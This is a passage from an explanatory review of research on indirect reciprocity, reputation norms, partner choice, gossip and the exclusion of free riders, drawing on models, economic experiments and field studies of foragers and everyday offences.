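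Two more recent papers extend these results. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out which norms are stable when mistakes occur but everyone shares the same view of each person. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), players learn from experience how to treat recipients. When they can see every record, all eight cooperative strategies are stable as long as the weight players give to the future exceeds c/b.

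### When observers disagree

People often see different things or misread what they see, so it is a simplification to assume that they share one view of everyone. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, everyone follows the same norm, but each observer keeps a private opinion of everybody else and sometimes assigns the wrong reputation. Donors also sometimes do the opposite of what they intended.

Stern judging magnifies these mistakes, because two observers who disagree about the recipient draw opposite conclusions from the same act. Suppose that everyone thinks well of Ada, and that observers misjudge 5% of what they see. When Ben helps Ada, 95% of observers think well of him. When Carla then helps Ben, most observers who think well of him approve of her and most of the others condemn her, so 90.5% think well of her. The person who helps Carla gets the approval of 86%. Each further act of help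 brings opinion of the helper a tenth closer to an even split. If someone refuses to help instead, opinion moves towards an even split by the same proportion, but the majority view of the refuser is the opposite of the majority view of the recipient.

In the long run, half of the population thinks well of any given person and half thinks badly of them. Rarer mistakes only delay this split. Once it happens, reputation no longer protects anyone, because someone who always refuses to help also looks good to half of the observers, those who think badly of the people refused.

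Under simple standing, helping earns approval whatever observers think of the recipient, so disagreements about the recipient matter only when the donor refuses to help. Under shunning, refusing always counts against the donor, and helping earns approval only from observers who consider the recipient good. If donors and observers each make mistakes 10% of the time, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas imply that the average person looks good to about 77% of observers under simple standing, 50% under stern judging and only 12% under shunning. The average under image scoring is also 50%, but observers largely agree about each person, with half of the people looking good to 90% of observers and the other half to 10%.

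Strict norms do the most damage to honest people's reputations, but lenient norms may not survive either. In simulations that Hilbe and colleagues published in 2018, the leading eight norms no longer did much for cooperation once information was private, noisy and incomplete. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which each of the eight competed with players who always help and players who always refuse. With b set at 5 and c at 1, the basic condition requires players to know more than one record in five. These players saw 90% of other people's interactions and misread 5% of them, yet cooperation rarely lasted. One of the more successful norms prevailed only 30% of the time, while unconditional defection prevailed 66% of the time. Simple standing and stern judging did not spread at all, and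 only consistent standing prevailed more than half of the time. The condition q > c/b is therefore necessary for cooperation but far from sufficient.

Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) reached a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*. With private opinions and no errors, many moral rules were stable, meaning that no rival rule could invade, but none was stable when errors occurred.

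Forgiveness helps in repeated dealings between the same two players, but it can backfire when people rely on reputation. When Schmid and colleagues had observers occasionally think well of someone they should have condemned under the norm, the share of unconditional defection rose from 66% to 79%. The observers forgave in private and at different times, so each pardon created another disagreement. The share barely changed when donors instead occasionally helped a person in bad standing, which others could see.

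More finely graded opinions may help. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues found that cooperation can become stable again when people keep numerical scores of one another and help anyone above a threshold. With such scores, a single misread act need not ruin a good reputation.

Gossip can also bring people's private opinions of others back into agreement, but only if the reports are mostly true. According to *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (2021), in two earlier studies where players could misrepresent reputations, players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable.

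### Choosing whom to help

All of these models pair individuals at random, so a discriminator regularly meets cheats and has to refuse them. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) let donors choose their recipients. A donor who can always find someone with a good record never needs to refuse anyone, which avoids the central problem of image scoring.

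Roberts simulated groups of 100 with b at 2 and c at 1, in which everyone knew everyone else's last action. A choosy donor drew group members at random until it found one with a good record, and settled for the last one drawn if the search took too long. With random pairing, players cooperated in an average of 52% of interactions over 10,000 generations, and the population swung between cooperation and defection. When donors could choose, players cooperated in 96% of interactions and the swings stopped.

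The records of those who received help partly explain the difference. Each recipient was scored on a scale from −1, if they had last refused to help, to 1, if they had last helped. The average score was −0.13 under random pairing, so help went to people almost regardless of what they had done. Under partner choice the average was 0.92, which means help went almost entirely to people who had last helped, even though nobody met the same partner repeatedly.

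Partner choice also made the more complicated norms almost unnecessary. Under random pairing, a version of standing raised cooperation to 85%. When donors could also choose their partners, cooperation reached 96% with either that norm or plain image scoring. People who choose partners by their acts alone do not have to decide whether an earlier refusal was justified, and that judgement causes much of the disagreement between observers.

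The 96% figure applies when choosing carries no penalty and all cooperative players choose. When choosiness could evolve, about half of the population was choosy and cooperation averaged 88%. When each rejected candidate also halved the donor's chance of interacting at all, cooperation averaged 80%. Cooperation was nearly as high in groups of ten as in groups of 100, but it fell to 71% in groups of four, where donors had few candidates to choose from.

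Roberts argues that choice also makes the condition on q easier to meet. Under random pairing, the condition depends on how much people know about the average stranger, but people who can choose may concentrate on those they know most about. If b is 5 and c is 1, random pairing requires people to know one record in five, so knowing one in ten is not enough. In a group of 100, however, someone who knows one in ten still knows the records of about ten people and can look for a good partner among them.

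The simulations are probably more favourable than a world with exploitative agents would be, for two reasons. First, simulated defectors wait for donors to choose them, whereas an agent can contact thousands of people itself. Someone who answers an unexpected message is safe only if they check the sender's record before helping. Second, records in the simulations are always accurate. When donors give almost entirely to people with good records, a forged record attracts much more help than it would if donors paid little attention to records.

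### What people do with a record

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested the idea with 79 people, who each had six chances to give money to another player. Donors could see how the recipient had treated others. They knew that they would not meet the same person with the roles reversed, so they could not expect repayment. On average, the people they gave money to had higher image scores than the people they refused.

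*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) lists nine earlier experiments of the same basic design, all of which found the same pattern, and adds another with 60 players in six groups. Players who received gifts had scores 0.92 points above the average for their group and round, while those who were refused had scores 0.46 points below it. The effect was modest, though, and in a second analysis it was significant only after the researchers left out 11 players who always or never gave. Players' final scores had no significant correlation with their earnings, and those who gave more often tended to end up with less. A game of about 12 rounds may be too short for players to earn back what they gave to build a reputation, especially when chance determines how often each player can give and receive.

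Donors in these experiments saw the recipient's score automatically. In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* (2018), Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues made people look for the information themselves. In each of more than 50 rounds, 152 Japanese students decided whether to give up 100 points so that a recipient would gain 300. The other players were computer programs. Before deciding, the students could open up to four pieces of information for free. Some showed whether the recipient had helped in a recent round. Others showed how cooperative the recipient's partner in that round had been, which a donor needs to know to judge whether a refusal was justified.

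The students opened no information in 14% of decisions and looked only at the recipient's own acts in another 25%. Students who first learned that the recipient had helped others made little use of anything else. But those who first saw refusals paid attention to whom the recipient had refused, and were less willing to help if those people had been cooperative. This is how observers judge under simple standing or stern judging, and it suggests that people can tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one when they look.

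Other students first learned that the recipient's earlier partners had bad records. They then looked at the recipient's own acts more than 60% of the time, but what they found had no significant effect on their decisions. Okada and colleagues call this selective inattention. It may be useful, since people who ignore how someone treated a cheat will not hold a justified refusal against that person. The finding rests on only 254 decisions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Okada and colleagues also report that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how much people use information about a recipient's earlier partners.

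Cooperation is not in serious danger just because donors leave some records unopened. Help in this game was worth three times what it cost, so donors had to know at least one record in three for cooperation to last, and the students looked at some information in 86% of their decisions. The larger risk is that in a quarter of decisions they looked only at the recipient's acts, which doesn't let them distinguish a cheat from someone who refused to help a cheat.

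## When do groups exclude free riders, and does it work?

In the donation game, refusing to help a cheat saves the cost c, but expelling a cheat from a group requires somebody to confront the cheat and perhaps make an enemy, while every member benefits. When a senior man told Cephu to go and hunt with his own band, the rest of the camp could have kept silent and benefited just as much. If everyone waits for someone else to act, the free riders stay. Economists call members who do their share of the common work but leave the excluding to others second-order free riders.

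### When exclusion pays for itself

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) compares exclusion with fines in a public goods game. In its main example, each of n = 5 members can contribute c = 1 to a pot, which is multiplied by r = 3 and shared equally. A contribution returns only 0.6 to the contributor, a loss of 0.4, but if everyone contributes, each member earns 2.

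Suppose Dora is the only contributor in a large population of free riders, and she is in a group with four of them. If she can only fine them, she loses 0.4 by contributing and also pays to impose the fines. Free riders in other groups, whom nobody fines, earn 0. Dora therefore earns less than the average free rider, however little the fines cost her, and her behaviour cannot spread.

If Dora can exclude the four, she keeps the whole pot of 3. She earns 2, less the cost of four exclusions, and the free riders earn nothing. Write g for the cost of excluding one person. Dora does better than the free riders when 4g is less than 2, so g must be below 0.5. The general condition is

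g < (r − 1)c/(n − 1).

When the cost of exclusion, g, is 0.1, Dora earns 1.6 and excluders take over the population from any starting number. If g is above the limit, they need a critical mass. When g is 1, for example, exclusion spreads only if more than half of the population already excludes free riders.

A fine hurts the free rider without giving anything to the person who imposes it, whereas exclusion leaves fewer people to share the pot. This also weakens the second-order problem. Suppose Dora's group contains one other contributor, Emil, who never excludes anyone, and three free riders. Dora expels the three, and she and Emil share a pot of 6. Emil earns 2 and Dora earns 1.7. If Dora had not expelled the free riders, she and Emil would have earned only 0.2 each. Excluders never end up in a group where the free riders stay, so they can earn more on average across the population even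 though they never earn the most in their own group.

Sasaki and Uchida's formulas also show what share of excluders to expect. Each free rider who stays takes 0.6 from every contributor, so paying 0.1 to remove one is worthwhile if the chance that none of the other three members would do it is above one in six. That holds as long as excluders make up less than about 45% of the population. Above that share, a contributor does better by leaving exclusion to others. Each small invasion of free riders therefore moves the share of excluders towards 45%, well above the 4.5% or so needed to keep rare free riders out.

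Fines have the opposite effect. If a fine takes 0.5 from each free rider, contributors are safe while more than 20% of them are punishers, who impose fines. But free riders reduce every contributor's earnings, and punishers also pay to impose fines, so they earn less than other contributors during an invasion. The share of punishers shrinks with each invasion until it drops below 20%, and free riders take over.

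Exclusion looks very strong in this model, partly because of some generous assumptions. Dora's contribution triples even when she is the only member left, which few joint ventures could match. Cephu's families could not have hunted well alone. The model also assumes that fewer sharers means larger shares, which is true of meat but not of a radio broadcast. And Dora has to be able to expel at least three of the four free riders to come out ahead. If she could expel only one, she would get 0.75 back from her contribution of 1 and lose money.

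The limit on g also falls as groups grow, from 0.5 with five members to 0.22 with ten. When exclusion sometimes failed, Sasaki and Uchida found that enough excluders remained at a cost of 0.18 but not at 0.28. Their most important assumption is that spotting a free rider costs little or nothing. If watching one another is costly even when nobody is cheating, members who don't watch earn more, and full cooperation is no longer stable.

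In the model in *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), exclusion by individual members can do better than exclusion by a shared institution when it only slightly reduces the excluder's payoff. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) emphasises timing, because a free rider keeps whatever it gained before the group acted. In the five-person example, a free rider among four contributors gets 2.4 a round, compared with 2 for contributing. Over ten rounds, the threat of exclusion after the eighth still deters it, because it would get 19.2 by free riding and 20 by contributing. The threat of exclusion after the ninth does not, because it would already have 21.6. This assumes that the free rider earns nothing after it is expelled, whereas one that can join another group straight away loses nothing.

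### Closing the door to newcomers

Groups can also refuse to admit someone. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) simulated 100 players who all began as free riders and knew one another's image scores. Before every game, the simulation randomly divided them into groups of five candidates. In some versions, candidates decided whether to join based on the group's reputation. In others, the group decided whether to admit them.

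Cooperation never evolved when players could only choose whether to join a group, because free riders could join too. It did evolve when groups rejected candidates who fell short of the average member's standard, or of the strictest member's. When one lenient member could approve a candidate alone, screening did little to help cooperation.

This seems to conflict with Aktipis's simulations, in which leaving bad groups was enough. The results probably differ because her cooperators could stay together after finding each other, whereas Nakamaru and Yokoyama's players met new candidates before every game. When membership changes constantly, being able to leave a group is a poor substitute for being able to refuse candidates.

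Real savings clubs take the same precaution. In a rotating savings club, members pay into a pot at each meeting and take turns receiving it, so a member who has already had the pot gains by disappearing. Nakamaru and a coworker interviewed a woman on the Japanese island of Sado who belonged to such a club with seven or eight other elderly women. The club admitted newcomers only if every member agreed.

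### Giving people the power to exclude

In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) had 216 people play three versions of a public goods game, in an order that varied between sessions. Each version had six rounds. In each round, people played in groups of four and received 10 points each, and any points they contributed to the group were doubled. Nobody met the same partner twice within a version.

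The basic version had neither gossip nor exclusion. In the gossip version, each player could send a note about one partner to the people that partner would meet next. In the third version, players read these notes and could then vote to exclude someone from the coming round. Two votes were enough to exclude a player, who then earned nothing that round.

| Version | Average contribution in round 1 (out of 10) | Average total over six rounds (out of 60) |
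|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 |

Contributions fell from round to round in the first two versions and rose in the third. The total for the third version is more impressive given that it counts every excluded player's contribution as zero. Players used more than 80% of their opportunities to gossip, and the less someone had given compared with the rest of the group, the more notes others wrote about them. Bad notes made exclusion more likely.

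Feinberg and colleagues did not test exclusion without gossip, but an earlier experiment did. *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) placed 128 students in groups of 16 for 15 periods. Each student received 10 experimental dollars per period, and each dollar contributed paid 0.2 dollars to every member. After each period except the last, members saw what everyone had given and could vote to expel people. If at least half of the group voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group, whose members received only 5 dollars per period and could not vote.

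Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67% of the students' money in the first period to 8% in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, contributions began at 83% and reached 98% in the twelfth period. Other groups played with expulsion twice, and in their second game all the remaining members contributed all their money in periods 10 through 13. Average earnings were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it, even when the average includes expelled members.

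Unlike Dora, members in these two experiments did not earn more by getting rid of a free rider. Feinberg and colleagues lowered the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 when a group excluded someone, so each point that the remaining three contributed was still worth half a point to each of them. Cinyabuguma and colleagues kept each member's return at 0.2 dollars per dollar contributed, whatever the size of the group. Expelling someone who gave nothing therefore did not change the others' immediate earnings, and expelling someone who gave a little reduced them. Most of the people the students expelled had just contributed something, on average about 6 of their 10 dollars. Those who voted for a successful expulsion also paid a small fee.

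Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that purely self-interested students would never have voted to expel anyone if they knew that all the others were equally self-interested. Students did vote to expel others, which suggests that Sasaki and Uchida's condition is sufficient for exclusion but not necessary. Annoyance at free riders may be enough to make people vote. In a typical game, 22% of the students never voted against anyone and 45% cast five or more votes. Students who gave more tended to cast fewer votes against low contributors. Some second-order free riding evidently does no harm if enough other people are willing to act.

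### Deterrence, removal and reform

Exclusion can raise cooperation by deterring people who would otherwise cheat, removing those who do, or reforming those whom the group lets back in. The experiments allow us to roughly separate these effects.

Deterrence is clearest in the first round, before anyone has been excluded. Feinberg and colleagues' players contributed 6.8 points in that round when they faced gossip and exclusion, compared with 4.9 in the basic version. Gossip alone accounted for more than half of the difference. Among Cinyabuguma's students, the corresponding rise was from 67% to 83%. Those students may have been influenced by an earlier game in which cooperation collapsed, but groups that faced expulsion from the outset started even higher, at 87%.

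The threat was so effective because students stood to lose much more from expulsion than they could gain by free riding. In a group of 16 where everyone contributes fully, each member earns 32 dollars a period. A student who kept everything would earn 40 dollars once, 8 more than by contributing. After expulsion, the same student would have only 5 dollars in each remaining period, 27 less than a member of the full group, because the second group never became large enough for contributing to be profitable.

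When the votes against students fell short of the half required for expulsion, the students who received more votes raised their next contribution by more. Most low contributors improved in time to avoid expulsion. The groups expelled fewer than three of their 16 members per game on average, so removal can't explain most of the improvement. Among the students who played both with and without expulsion and were never expelled, all but one gave more under the threat, and the exception gave everything in both games.

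Feinberg and colleagues' groups excluded people far more often. Players were excluded 15% of the time, and since each group could exclude only one of its four members, well over half of the groups must have done so in a typical round. Excluding even a low contributor can reduce what the others earn. If three members would give 9 points each and a fourth would give 3, each of the three ends the round with 16 points if the fourth stays and 14.5 if the fourth is excluded. Earnings were indeed lower in the early rounds. Individual players did not earn more than in the other versions until the fifth round, and groups as a whole did not until the sixth. A group that expected to stay together for three rounds would have done better without exclusion.

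Players who returned after exclusion gave 2.86 points more than in the round before they were excluded, while other players' contributions rose by only 0.26 over the same period. Part of this increase would probably have happened anyway, because someone who has just given unusually little tends to give more the next time. But players who gave less than half of their points in the first round raised their average contribution from 2.67 to 7.84 by the sixth, which is too large a change to dismiss in this way. They were still under threat of exclusion, so their character may not have improved even though their behaviour did. Feinberg and colleagues note that ostracised people became less helpful in some other studies. They suggest that the players in their experiment cooperated because another exclusion would have left them with nothing.

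Reform also depends on being able to return. Cinyabuguma's expelled students could not return, and most soon stopped contributing. In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval (2020) let people return and varied the length of their exclusion. Longer exclusion led to more cooperation afterwards, but only if the group had not chosen the length itself. When members had voted on the length, a quicker return limited retaliation. Cooperation after a return also depended on what people believed about the intentions of those who had punished them. Someone who sees the exclusion as spite has little reason to make amends. With an AI agent, the controller would have to learn the lesson, but may feel little of the loss.

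### Gossip compared with fines

The first-round results suggest that people behave better when others can merely talk about them. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) compared this effect with that of fines. They recruited 265 Americans online to play four rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with new partners each round. Some could send notes to their partners' future partners, some could spend 1 point to take 3 from another player, some could do both, and some could do neither.

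Players contributed 7.4 of their 10 points per round if they could gossip and 6.4 if they couldn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. Fines made a smaller difference, 7.2 compared with 6.6, which could easily be chance. The effects on earnings were much clearer. The option to gossip raised a player's total from 55.9 points to 64.3, whereas the option to fine lowered it from 65.0 to 55.2. Players who could do both spent about 0.5 points a round on fines, compared with 1.2 for those who could only fine.

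The comparison somewhat favours gossip, since notes were free and four rounds may be too few for fines to show their full effect. Fines began to raise contributions in the last two rounds. An experimenter also stood in for missing participants and always contributed 5 points, which adds some noise. Nobody in this experiment could exclude anyone, so a player who read a bad note could respond only by giving less, which hurt the whole group. Without exclusion, a warning about a free rider also gives everyone else a reason to contribute less, which may be why gossip alone did not stop contributions from declining in Feinberg and colleagues' second version.

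### Excluding the wrong person

Groups in these experiments rarely excluded the wrong people. Feinberg and colleagues report that groups never excluded their highest contributors. The students in Cinyabuguma's experiment expelled only people who gave the least or close to it, although a few students voted against people who gave a lot.

These groups had good information, however. Cinyabuguma's students saw exact records. Feinberg and colleagues' players relied on notes, but the writers had little reason to lie, because they would not meet the same partner again in that version. But honest notes can still be wrong. Some notes in Wu and colleagues' gossip experiment reported that a player had given 11 points, when the maximum was 10. In another case, one partner wrote that a player had given 10 points, and another wrote that the same player had given nothing in that round.

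A vote corrects such errors when members make them independently, but not when everyone believes the same false rumour. Suppose that each of 15 members has a 10% chance of wrongly condemning an honest colleague, and that expulsion takes eight votes. If the members make their mistakes independently, they will expel the colleague about three times in 100,000. If they all rely on one report that has a 10% chance of being false, they will expel the colleague one time in ten.

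Strict admission rules have a similar weakness. Cooperation did well in Nakamaru and Yokoyama's simulations when any one member could veto a candidate, but their players knew everyone's true record. If each of four members had a 10% chance of misjudging an honest candidate, the group would reject that person 34% of the time. Rejecting candidates only when all four members object would prevent nearly all of these mistakes, but it would also admit any free rider who could win over one member, and this rule failed in the simulations.

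People may also exclude honest partners on purpose. Dora expelled free riders because it increased her share, and expelling contributors would do the same if their contributions stayed in the pot. In a group of five contributors, each receives 3 from the pot. If four expelled the fifth after everyone had contributed, each of the four would receive 3.75. Sasaki and Uchida briefly explored a strategy that expels both free riders and contributors who fail to exclude them. In their preliminary simulations, it often lost out to ordinary excluders and contributors. This is reassuring, but the simulations assumed that everyone could see who had contributed.

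Gossip can also be malicious. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, object that earlier experiments concentrated on gossip meant to help the listener. When they also considered other motives, they found that gossip mostly reduced cooperation. Feinberg and colleagues' results therefore apply to groups whose members mostly try to inform one another, and are weaker evidence about groups in which some members gain by misleading the rest.

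### When the threat ends

The students in Cinyabuguma's experiment knew that the fifteenth period was the last and that no expulsion vote would follow it. In all the games with expulsion, contributions stayed near the maximum for most of the game, then fell sharply in that final period. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that fear of expulsion was the main reason contributions had been high. They also suggest that the threat kept the students from learning to trust one another, because nobody could tell whether others were contributing willingly or out of fear.

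A threat can also end earlier. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, groups could vote to expel members only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. Some groups also voted after the tenth round on whether to punish the remaining members, and this added threat raised contributions before the second vote.

Not every ending has such an effect. In the sixth and last round of Feinberg and colleagues' game, the players who had started out least generous were still giving most of their points. Gossip may also leave people with better habits than fear of expulsion does. After their public goods game, Wu and colleagues' participants played a trust game with new partners and no gossip. One player could send up to 10 points, which were tripled, and the other decided how much to return. Those who had earlier been able to gossip sent 7.9 points and returned 40%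 of what they received, while the others sent 6.4 and returned 32%. The trust game lasted only two rounds, so it is not clear how long the difference would persist.

A member who plans to leave creates the same problem even if the group has no fixed end. For example, exclusion cannot deter the final defection in a romance-baiting scam, and the victim doesn't know it is coming.

### Groups too large to watch

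Free riders are harder to spot in large groups, and free riding is more tempting because each contribution returns less to its giver. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) tested whether partner choice and fines still work in large groups. It assigned 1,132 people to groups of 4, 20 or 40. Each person decided once whether to put 20 tokens into a pot that was multiplied by 1.6. Each token therefore returned 0.4 tokens to its giver in a group of 4, but only 0.04 in a group of 40.

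Some participants decided anonymously whether to contribute. Others knew beforehand that some or all members would see their decision and then choose partners for a second, profitable task, and that anyone nobody chose would be left out. A third set knew that members could fine one another. Both partner choice and fines raised cooperation, and neither effect differed significantly between group sizes. In groups of 40, 83% contributed when members could choose partners and 73% when members could fine one another.

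This is encouraging evidence about deterrence, but participants made a single decision before anyone had chosen or fined them, so the experiment could not measure whether free riders were removed or changed their behavior. The estimated effect of fines was also weaker in the larger groups, which could be chance or a real difference. Most importantly, the researchers guaranteed that people would see one another's decisions, so no participant had to find out what 39 others had done.

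In Sasaki and Uchida's model, a lone free rider among four contributors gets 2.4 if nobody notices and nothing if the group excludes it in time, whereas contributing would bring 2. The threat of exclusion therefore deters free riding only if its chance is above one in six. In a group of 40 with the same multiplier on contributions, that chance must be nearly one in three, because the free rider gives up more by contributing. The share of excluders needed nevertheless falls to about 1% of the population if each of them can see all 39 other members. If each member is visible to only four others, excluders must make up about 9%, and no number of them is enough if nobody can see what a member does.

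## Do these defences work outside the laboratory?

In the experiments on gossip and exclusion, the experimenters did much of the work of gossiping and excluding for the players, and players who voted against a free rider didn't have to live beside that person afterwards. Field studies show what people do without such help, in real relationships and with real stakes. But researchers in the field can seldom change one thing and hold the rest constant, so most of this evidence is correlational.

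### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

The Ju/'hoansi are a people of the Kalahari, in Botswana and Namibia, and in the mid-1970s many still lived mainly by hunting and gathering. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) analysed her notes on 308 conversations from 1974 and 1996–97, in six villages of 20 to 40 people. In blocks of three or four hours, she had written down whatever groups of more than three people talked about. By the 1990s the villagers got most of their living from government rations, wages, craft sales and pensions. They complained about different things than before, but who criticised whom, and with what result, had hardly changed.

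Criticism came up in 171 conversations and praise in only 22. In seven cases out of ten the target was present or within earshot, so much of this talk was open rebuke rather than gossip. It led to the following outcomes:

| Main outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The target heard it and did not visibly respond | 66 |
| Group opinion turned against the target | 44 |
| The target made amends or considered doing so | 22 |
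| Others told the critic to stop | 12 |
| The target argued back | 8 |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 7 |
| People refused to share or deal with the target | 5 |
| Violence | 5 |
| Ostracism | 2 |

Wiessner estimates that about a third of the targets who showed no response later changed their behaviour. Together with the targets who made amends or considered it, they account for roughly one case in four. Groups got a visible reaction far more often than lone critics did, but much of the difference comes from cases in which group opinion hardened. Targets made amends or considered it only somewhat more often when a group criticised them (14% of cases) than when one person did (9%).

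Free riders drew little of this criticism. Of 235 complaints, 32 concerned people who were repeatedly stingy, greedy or lazy, and only five of those were about low effort, although every camp had capable adults who produced far less than others. Free riders instead had lower standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. This is partner choice, but it takes years to work, and free riders keep eating with the camp in the meantime.

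Expulsion was rare and was mostly a punishment for sexual conduct. One village refused to share with a family because the wife drank and had affairs and the children were unruly, and even asked Wiessner to give them nothing. The family left, but after the wife died, the village welcomed the husband and children back. One of the best hunters in the area went into exile after others accused him of incest, but two decades later he was a respected member of the community. The camps were so small that when someone left, the others lost a hunter, a child-minder or a useful set of relatives, so people usually wanted the offender to reform and stay.

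A valuable member could also get away with a lot of selfish behaviour. One ageing village leader kept trying to take more than his share and hide what he had. Whenever his standing was about to hit a new low, he regained his influence by killing a large animal and sharing the meat, or by performing brilliantly for tourists, and he died before his opponents could depose him.

Several customs made criticism less risky for the critics. They often began with mockery or mime, which targets could take in good humour. Women made all eight complaints about meat sharing, because the same words from a man might have started a fight. In two-thirds of the cases of group criticism, some of those present stayed silent or talked about something else, so the target still had enough friends to remain in the camp. Nobody punished these bystanders, whom theorists would call second-order free riders, and their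 silence kept a rebuke from turning into an expulsion.

Of 124 cases of group criticism among the Ju/'hoansi, 11 had bad consequences for the critics, and none of these concerned sharing or free riding. But the risk grew between 1993 and 2003. As social change and alcohol spread, killings increased enormously, and offenders faced few consequences. In Wiessner's view, punishers now stood to lose so much that even people willing to make sacrifices to punish offenders held back. The villagers still knew who the offenders were, so better information would not have restored the defence.

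### Cooperative camps without fixed cooperators

In the models, assortment often arises because cooperators find one another and stay together. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, are a hard test of this idea because they often move between camps and live with many people who are not close relatives. Researchers used a public goods game to measure cooperation in 56 Hadza camps in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2016. They collected data on 383 people, 137 of them in at least two of those years.

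In every year, contributions varied much more between camps than within them. Generous people therefore tended to live among generous people, as Fletcher and Doebeli's condition requires. The best predictor of what someone gave was what their campmates gave in the same year. Across repeated visits, the researchers found little sign that individuals were consistently generous or selfish, or that two people who gave similar amounts were more likely to share a camp later. These findings count against the explanation that generous people seek one another out.

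The Hadza thus seem to adapt to their campmates. They may copy them, return their generosity or follow local norms. People in the same camp may also behave alike because they share the same luck with food, which a correlation between campmates cannot rule out. The finding also does not show that partner choice is absent, since people might avoid a few notorious individuals and otherwise mix freely.

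This kind of assortment protects cooperation, but unlike choosing good partners, it does not keep a stubborn free rider out of a generous camp. If people match what those around them give, the free rider both takes from the others and leads them to give less.

Other foragers do not seem to favour cooperative partners either. In *A friend in need is a friend indeed*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2018) studied resource transfers in experiments with Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. Need predicted the transfers, but cooperators' tendency to favour one another did not. Helping according to need is sensible where anyone may run short, but it works only if people can tell who is really in need. Campmates can see whether someone has food, but a person who answers a stranger's plea online usually can't check whether the need is real.

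### Responses to everyday offences

Ordinary life in a rich country offers many more ways to avoid someone. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 257 Dutch adults on their phones every evening for two weeks. Participants reported whether anyone had done something wrong that day, to them or to someone else, and how they had responded. They completed 2,888 surveys and reported about 1,500 offences, which could be as minor as a friend's lie. The researchers asked about the same events again one to two weeks later. Participants could report more than one response to an offence.

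| Response | Same day | Same day, if present at the offence | One to two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told someone else about it | 44% | 46% | 45% |
| Confronted the offender | 35% | 43% | 25% |
| Avoided the offender | 35% | 37% | 28% |

Gossip was the most common response overall, but people who were present confronted the offender almost as often as they gossiped. They were more likely to confront someone they valued or had more power than. The odds of confrontation were about three times as high for victims as for onlookers. When people had less power than the offender, or thought the act was more seriously wrong, they turned to gossip and avoidance instead.

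This pattern makes sense as self-protection, because a person who has done something seriously wrong may retaliate. But it means the worst offenders are less likely to hear objections from people who know what they did. Whether they face consequences then depends on who else hears about it and what those people can do.

Molho and colleagues measured how often people use these defences. They did not measure how much the responses harmed offenders or whether offenders changed their behaviour, so their figures can't establish how well the defences work. The data are also self-reported, and asking about wrongdoing every night may have made participants notice more of it and respond more often. Two-thirds of the sample were women and most had a degree, so the exact percentages may not hold for other groups.

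### How much depends on costly punishment?

In experiments with fines, costly punishment seemed central to human cooperation. These experiments inspired the theory of strong reciprocity, which holds that people will make sacrifices to reward fair behaviour and punish unfair behaviour even when they get nothing back. Guala, a philosopher of social science, objected in a 2012 review that such experiments show what people will do in a laboratory, but not that costly punishment keeps cooperation going outside it. In his view, real communities mostly rely on sanctions that are less of a burden to the people who impose them.

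Much of the field evidence on free riding supports him. The Ju/'hoansi ignored shirkers more often than they rebuked them. Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, most conflicts arise between close relatives and regular partners, who generally prefer reconciliation to revenge. People with few long-term interests in common withdraw more often than they punish when one lets another down.

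But the Ju/'hoansi did not treat every offender this way. In a quarter of the 171 cases of criticism, individuals were managing their own relationships, which self-interest can easily explain. In the other 128, a group criticised someone, usually for disrupting the community. Wiessner tested several selfish explanations for why people joined in. She never saw anyone punished for staying silent, so fear of punishment did not explain it. Family loyalty explained a little, because a critic's parents, children and siblings made up 19% of those who joined in but only 10% of the surrounding villagers. People did not seem to criticise to impress possible partners, since those of courting age did it least. She concludes that the evidence gives some support to strong reciprocity, while granting that everyone benefits from living in a harmonious group.

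The same conversations therefore support Guala where the offence was laziness and his opponents where it was troublemaking. One objection to his review is that it does not separate punishment by victims from punishment by bystanders. The distinction seems to matter, because victims in the Dutch data were much more willing than bystanders to confront offenders.

The dispute is also partly about what counts as a costly sanction. Most group criticism among the Ju/'hoansi left the critics almost no worse off, but 3% of all the cases ended in violence. Imposing a sanction can therefore take courage even if it does little harm on average to the people who impose it. For free riding in particular, though, I think the field evidence points mainly to talk and withdrawal.

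### Boycotts across the Mediterranean

Withdrawal hurts a cheat much more when people who never dealt with the victim join in. The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. An agent in Sicily selling goods for a merchant in Egypt could keep the money or report a false price. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders formed a "coalition" in which an agent who cheated one merchant lost the others' business too.

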